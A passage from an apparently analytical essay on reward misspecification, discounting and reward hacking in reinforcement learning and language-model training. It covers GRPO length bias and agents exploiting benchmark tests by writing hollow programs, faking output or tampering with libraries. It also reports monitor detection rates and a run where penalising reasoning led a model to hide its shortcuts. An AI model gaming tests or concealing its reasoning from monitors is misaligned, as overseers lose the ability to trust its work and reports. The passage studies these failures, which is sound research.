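With $\lambda = 1$ this is the true reward, and with $\lambda = 2$ it is the true reward minus an extra penalty for cheating. The robot never receives the true reward directly, but the designer has reconstructed it from other measurements. This requires a reliable way to detect when the robot covers dirt, which the designer could also have used to stop counting covered cells as clean.

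The second agent delivered two pieces but was still carrying a third at the end by Osei's own figures, although Osei writes that this behaviour had disappeared. Its total under the corrected reward was therefore $2 - 1 = 1$. Putting the third piece in the bin would have raised it to 3, so the remaining failure looks like poor training. This fits Osei's report that the robot moved back and forth near the edges of the grid. Demonstrations mattered a great deal. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and the true score fell back towards that of the first agent.

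All of this happened on one layout, and Osei reports no repeated training runs. (The totals for the first agent don't quite add up either. A final score of 23 means that three pieces had left the sensor's view, but the accounts list only two.)

### Giving doubtful rewards less weight

Osei's penalty works only for exploits that the designer already knows about. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a method for exploits the designer doesn't know about. The method gives less weight to a reward when there is disagreement about it. This "discounting" is unrelated to $\gamma$ or to how far away a reward is.

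The agent keeps five separate estimates of the value of each action. It also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It then chooses the action with the highest score

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda\,(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ measures how much they differ and $\sigma_h$ measures how much the annotators differ. Singha mostly uses $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. If an action has an estimated value of 4, the five estimates agree and $\sigma_h$ is 1.25, its score falls to $4/2.25$, or about 1.8.

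The main test is a grid with a goal worth 10 and a trap that gives a proxy reward of 4 on every visit, although the true reward penalises it. The trap doesn't end the run, so an agent can step in and out of it in a positive-reward loop. On the 6 by 6 grid, an agent can visit the trap up to 18 times in 40 steps. An ordinary agent made about 16 visits, while Singha's made almost none. On a 10 by 10 grid with three traps, visits fell by 93.6%.

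An agent can avoid the trap without learning the task, and it is unclear whether Singha's agent learned the task on the smaller grid. Its average true return was −4.0, which is exactly what 40 steps at −0.1 add up to if the agent never reaches the goal. But its average proxy return was 9.1, which is what a direct walk to the goal would earn. These figures are hard to reconcile. They also differ by 13.1, while Singha reports a gap of 3.2. For the larger grid, one table lists 10 visits to traps over the last 100 runs and another lists 274.

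A more basic problem is that one of the simulated annotators gives much noisier ratings in the traps than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2, so the annotators' disagreement shows where the reward is wrong. Without that disagreement, the agent visited the trap about 4 times per run, so disagreement among the value estimates does help by itself. But those estimates tend to converge as the agent gains experience, including of the trap.

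Under this formula, uncertainty makes an action with a negative value look better. For example, dividing −4 by 2 gives −2. Singha's proof that more uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values, and many tasks that penalize each step have negative ones. The proof that learning converges also assumes fixed weights, but in practice the weights change as the value estimates change.

Singha reports similar success with two simulated walking robots. On one, Walker2d, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while Singha's stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the right level because a reference policy with a penalty for jerky movement scored about that much. This standard counts a lower return as success by definition, so one would have to look at the agent's movements to tell whether it walked better or just learned less.

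The method relies on large errors in the reward coming with large disagreement. That may hold when annotators are tired or careless, but it fails when they all make the same mistake, because their ratings then agree and the wrong reward keeps its full weight. Booth and colleagues found such a shared mistake among their experts, who typically rewarded the agent for not being thirsty.

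## Language models trained without discounting

Many of the agents in games and simulators had a discount factor below 1, but developers of large language models usually train without discounting. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), standard training from human feedback has not used a discount. The returns are still finite because the model normally receives a reward only once.

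### An answer as an episode

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. A run stops when the model writes a special end token or uses up its token budget. For an agent that uses tools, developers can also treat a whole turn, such as a message containing one command, as a single action.

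In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the finished answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In training from human feedback, a model fitted to people's choices scores the whole answer instead. Every earlier token earns nothing, so with $\gamma = 1$ the return is

$$0 + 0 + \dots + 0 + r_{\text{end}} = r_{\text{end}}$$

When a program checks the answer, the expected return is therefore the probability that the answer is correct, as Ayoub and colleagues note. An answer that never ends never receives the final reward, so its return is 0. Lee and Ryu point out that a single finite reward at the end satisfies the assumption behind their convergence results for $\gamma = 1$.

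The token budget also limits the return. Even if every token earned a reward, a run of at most $H$ tokens could not return more than $H\,r_{\max}$. (In the model of Ayoub and colleagues, the program also checks an answer that hits the limit, so an unfinished answer can still earn 1 if it already contains the right result.)

### A bonus for every tool call

This protection weakens as soon as a developer adds intermediate rewards. Suppose an agent repairs software. A successful repair earns a reward of 1, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time after ten tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. Early in training, the agent guesses without looking at the files, so the developer adds a reward of 0.01 for every call.

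Finishing after ten calls now returns $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$ on average. An agent that repeatedly opens the same file has earned $0.01n$ after $n$ calls, which exceeds 0.7 from call 71 onwards. With no limit on calls, its return is infinite, as in the race. With a limit of 500 calls, idling throughout returns 5. The best policy is to idle for 490 calls and then do the repair, which returns 5.6.

Whether a discount helps depends on its size. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per call, idling forever is worth more than finishing after ten calls (1 versus about 0.64), but with $\gamma = 0.98$ it is worth less (0.5 versus about 0.59). Capping the total bonus at 0.1 works without a discount, because idling can then never return more than 0.1.

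Each call lengthens this agent's transcript, so the agent never returns to an earlier state and, strictly speaking, never loops. The sum still keeps growing because the bonus doesn't depend on what the transcript contains.

### A charge that makes giving up pay

Now suppose the developer instead charges 0.01 per call to save money. A harder repair takes 80 calls and also succeeds 60% of the time, so attempting it returns $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. Giving up on the first call returns −0.01. In general, an attempt of $n$ calls with success probability $p$ and a charge of $c$ per call is worth making only if

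$$p > c\,(n-1)$$

which here means at most 60 calls. The agent will do short repairs and abandon long ones, for the same reason that an agent in the corridor takes the pit. All the returns are finite.

A small penalty per step and a discount close to 1 can differ a lot on long tasks, although Ayoub and colleagues treat them as equivalent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per call and no penalty, the 80-call repair has an expected discounted return of $0.6 \times 0.99^{79} \approx 0.27$, while giving up returns 0, so the agent still attempts the repair. But it would submit a quick guess instead if the guess had a 30% chance of being right.

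Experiments with language models show milder versions of this. Ayoub and colleagues warn that if a model's policy changes too fast under discounting, the model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so they penalise it for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. They also discount only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or left zeros off long numbers. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a lower discount factor on the reward for correctness made a model quickly abandon approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to the answer.

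### Why answers get longer

With one reward at the end and $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer earns the same return whether it has 200 tokens or 20,000. If more text raises the chance of success even slightly, the objective favours writing it. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* illustrates this with a system that samples several answers and picks the best. The system's undiscounted value keeps rising with the number of samples, but its discounted value rises and then falls. Some growth in length is therefore optimal under this reward. If users also care about cost and waiting time, the reward is misspecified because it omits them.

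Some of the growth has nothing to do with the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, wrote steadily longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in its training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $\hat A_i$. In the update, each token of answer $i$ then gets the weight

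$$\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Their tokens get weights of −0.01 and −0.001. At the first token where the answers differ, the update penalizes the short answer's token ten times as heavily. The model therefore shifts towards long wrong answers, although both kinds have a return of 0. For correct answers the advantage is positive, so the model shifts towards short ones.

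Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With the resulting method, Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped getting longer and the model reasoned as well as before. They found the same division by length in every popular open-source implementation they checked for PPO, the older algorithm that was also used to train the Hopper robot.

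Other experiments support this explanation, though some are small. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it learned from both correct and incorrect responses than when it learned only from correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), the average length of a model's wrong answers rose from 281 to 295 tokens over the first 100 steps of GRPO training, while its correct answers stayed at 212, but these averages come from only 100 questions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that removing the length bias didn't change its comparison of how much models learn from correct and from incorrect answers.

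The same division by length can also make answers shorter overall. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how this happens in GSPO, a relative of GRPO. GSPO leaves many more tokens out of each update than GRPO does, and correct answers dominate what remains. Dividing by length favours short correct answers, so the responses get shorter.

This may also explain why Liu and colleagues removed the division by length to control the length of answers, while Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) restored it for the same purpose in *Ring-Zero*. Both can be right if the division lengthens answers while most of them are wrong and shortens them once most are correct. Tang and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters and at first left out the division to encourage long reasoning. The answers became far too long and repetitive, and training became unstable. They then took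 the shortest correct answer from several attempts at each question, had the model cut whatever it judged redundant, and retrained the original model on the results. They put the division back for the next stage because they expected length to grow without bound otherwise.

### Paying for shorter answers

Other fixes change the reward itself. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several, including ThinkPrune, which rewards a correct answer only if it fits within a token budget that shrinks during training. But *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* found that with enough training, models exploit rewards based on length, though a penalty for repetition reduces the problem. The penalty worked best with a low discount factor, while the reward for correctness needed a high one, so the training used a separate factor for each.

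Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for correctness by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. The table shows some of their results for three openly available models, with the undiscounted figure first.

| Model | Mathematics test | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 and 91.1 | 218 and 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 and 81.1 | 125 and 109 |
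| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 and 64.6 | 491 and 385 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 and 61.0 | 1,134 and 716 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 and 35.7 | 1,060 and 708 |

Discounting made answers 13% to 37% shorter. Accuracy stayed about the same in most cases, partly because Ayoub and colleagues considered only discounts that had not lowered accuracy in training. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

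### Passing the test without doing the task

Length is a mild problem compared with rewards that a model can earn without doing the work. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for such rewards in 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, where an agent types commands into a computer and an automated test checks the result. They told models to look for ways to pass the test without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round of checks, they confirmed that 331 of the tasks (18%) could be exploited.

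Their dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In 62% of them, the agent wrote a program that passed the tests but did no real work. In 29% it made up the expected output, and in 12% it replaced or altered system programs or standard software libraries. A run can fall into more than one category. The exploits are specific to each task, so the benchmarks' maintainers can't block them all with a single fix.

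In these failures, the reward is misspecified but the return is finite. The model is rewarded once for passing the test, and then the run ends. A program that passes without doing the task gets the same reward as one that does it. Increasing the reward for passing wouldn't help even in principle, because it would increase equally for both programs.

Every model had instructions to cheat, so the 18% figure reflects the tests rather than how the models usually behave. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task legitimately in 42% of these runs, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A legitimate solution may mean that the model declined to cheat or that it found no exploit.

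*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two exploits in each of 89 terminal tasks: a hidden solution and tests that the agent can read. This lets a program count cheating reliably by recording whether the agent used them, though it misses any exploit that nobody planted. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines existing collections and reports experiments on 72,384 examples from nine datasets. Some of the agents in these datasets cheated without being told to.

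### Detecting exploits

Bercovich and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 read the runs and rate how suspicious each was. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a much smaller network on the same dataset, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost per run. The table shows the share of exploits that each detector caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs.

| What the detector could read | GPT-5.4 | Small network |
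|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the instruction to cheat | 82% | not tested |
| Reasoning rewritten to hide the cheating, plus commands and output | 62% | 83% |
| Commands and output only | 44% | 9% |

The top row overstates GPT-5.4's performance, because an instruction to cheat is a strong clue. Belenky and colleagues also removed 34% of the rewritten runs because these still seemed to mention the instruction. On the cleaned data GPT-5.4 caught 71%, so the small network's lead is narrower than the table suggests. A new small network trained only on commands and output caught 23%.

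Both detectors therefore relied heavily on what the agent wrote about its own actions. Without that text, a monitor would be hard to use where cheating is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained an exploit, GPT-5.4 would catch 44 of them and wrongly flag 495 honest runs.

### A penalty on the reasoning

A model's reasoning is a useful clue only if training doesn't teach the model to leave things out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

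For example, suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a check and loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The shortcut always passes, and an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.4 for an honest attempt, 0.5 for a shortcut the reasoning mentions, and 1 for a shortcut it doesn't mention. With this penalty, the model does better by hiding the shortcut, and an honest attempt still has the lowest expected reward.

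*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, these words stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

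The 61% drop is in words, not in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, from 1,000 to 1,260. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, but in far fewer words. A developer who tracked only the words would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

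### What causes the exploits

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* and propose three causes of reward hacking. The first is compression, in which a single score has to stand for many things people want, so good and bad answers can get the same score. The second is optimization, which moves the model towards the bad answers that score well, especially if they are easier to produce. The third is that the model and its evaluator can adapt to each other during training in ways that preserve the evaluator's blind spots.

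They also sort exploits by what the model takes advantage of. A model may use surface features that evaluators like, such as length or flattery, or reach a correct answer through made-up reasoning. It may also manipulate the judge or change the tests themselves. Most of the exploits in *Terminal Wrench* involve hollow work or tampering with the test environment.

The compression explanation fits the evidence well. A clear example is a test that passes both a working program and one that only appears to work. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues on unhackable proxies also implies that almost any simplified score can rank some policies in the opposite order from the true reward. But Wang and colleagues go too far when they call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of such training, because the existence of a reversal among all possible policies doesn't mean that training will lead to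 it.

The survey also suggests that models can learn to treat the evaluator as a target separate from the task, but the evidence is mixed. According to *why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success, so the exploitation is not just a crude habit. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test of whether reinforcement learning makes models favour what their grader likes over what others want. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

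### Will long-running agents bring infinite returns back?

On a task with thousands of steps, a single reward at the end gives the agent little to learn from, so developers have a strong incentive to add rewards along the way. Some jobs, such as monitoring a server, have no natural end.

The problem gets worse as the limit on calls rises, even though every training run has to stop and its rewards therefore have a finite sum. In the repair example, if the limit is 50 calls, a prize of 0.67 for a successful repair is enough to make finishing after ten calls better than idling. If the limit is 5,000 calls, the prize has to be more than 83. A bonus that did little harm in short tasks can therefore outweigh the prize for finishing when a developer lengthens the tasks, even if nobody changes the reward.

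The learning algorithm could also reintroduce an infinite return if it adds an estimated value for the last state when a time limit interrupts a run, as Pardo and colleagues recommend. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimated value of idling would then keep rising, like that of circling in the race, even though every run is finite. GRPO avoids this because it doesn't estimate the values of states, but PPO normally estimates them.

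The older problem is therefore likely to recur where developers reward each step of a very long or endless task without discounting. The exploits in *Terminal Wrench* needed none of these conditions, since an agent that tampers with a test collects its reward once and stops.
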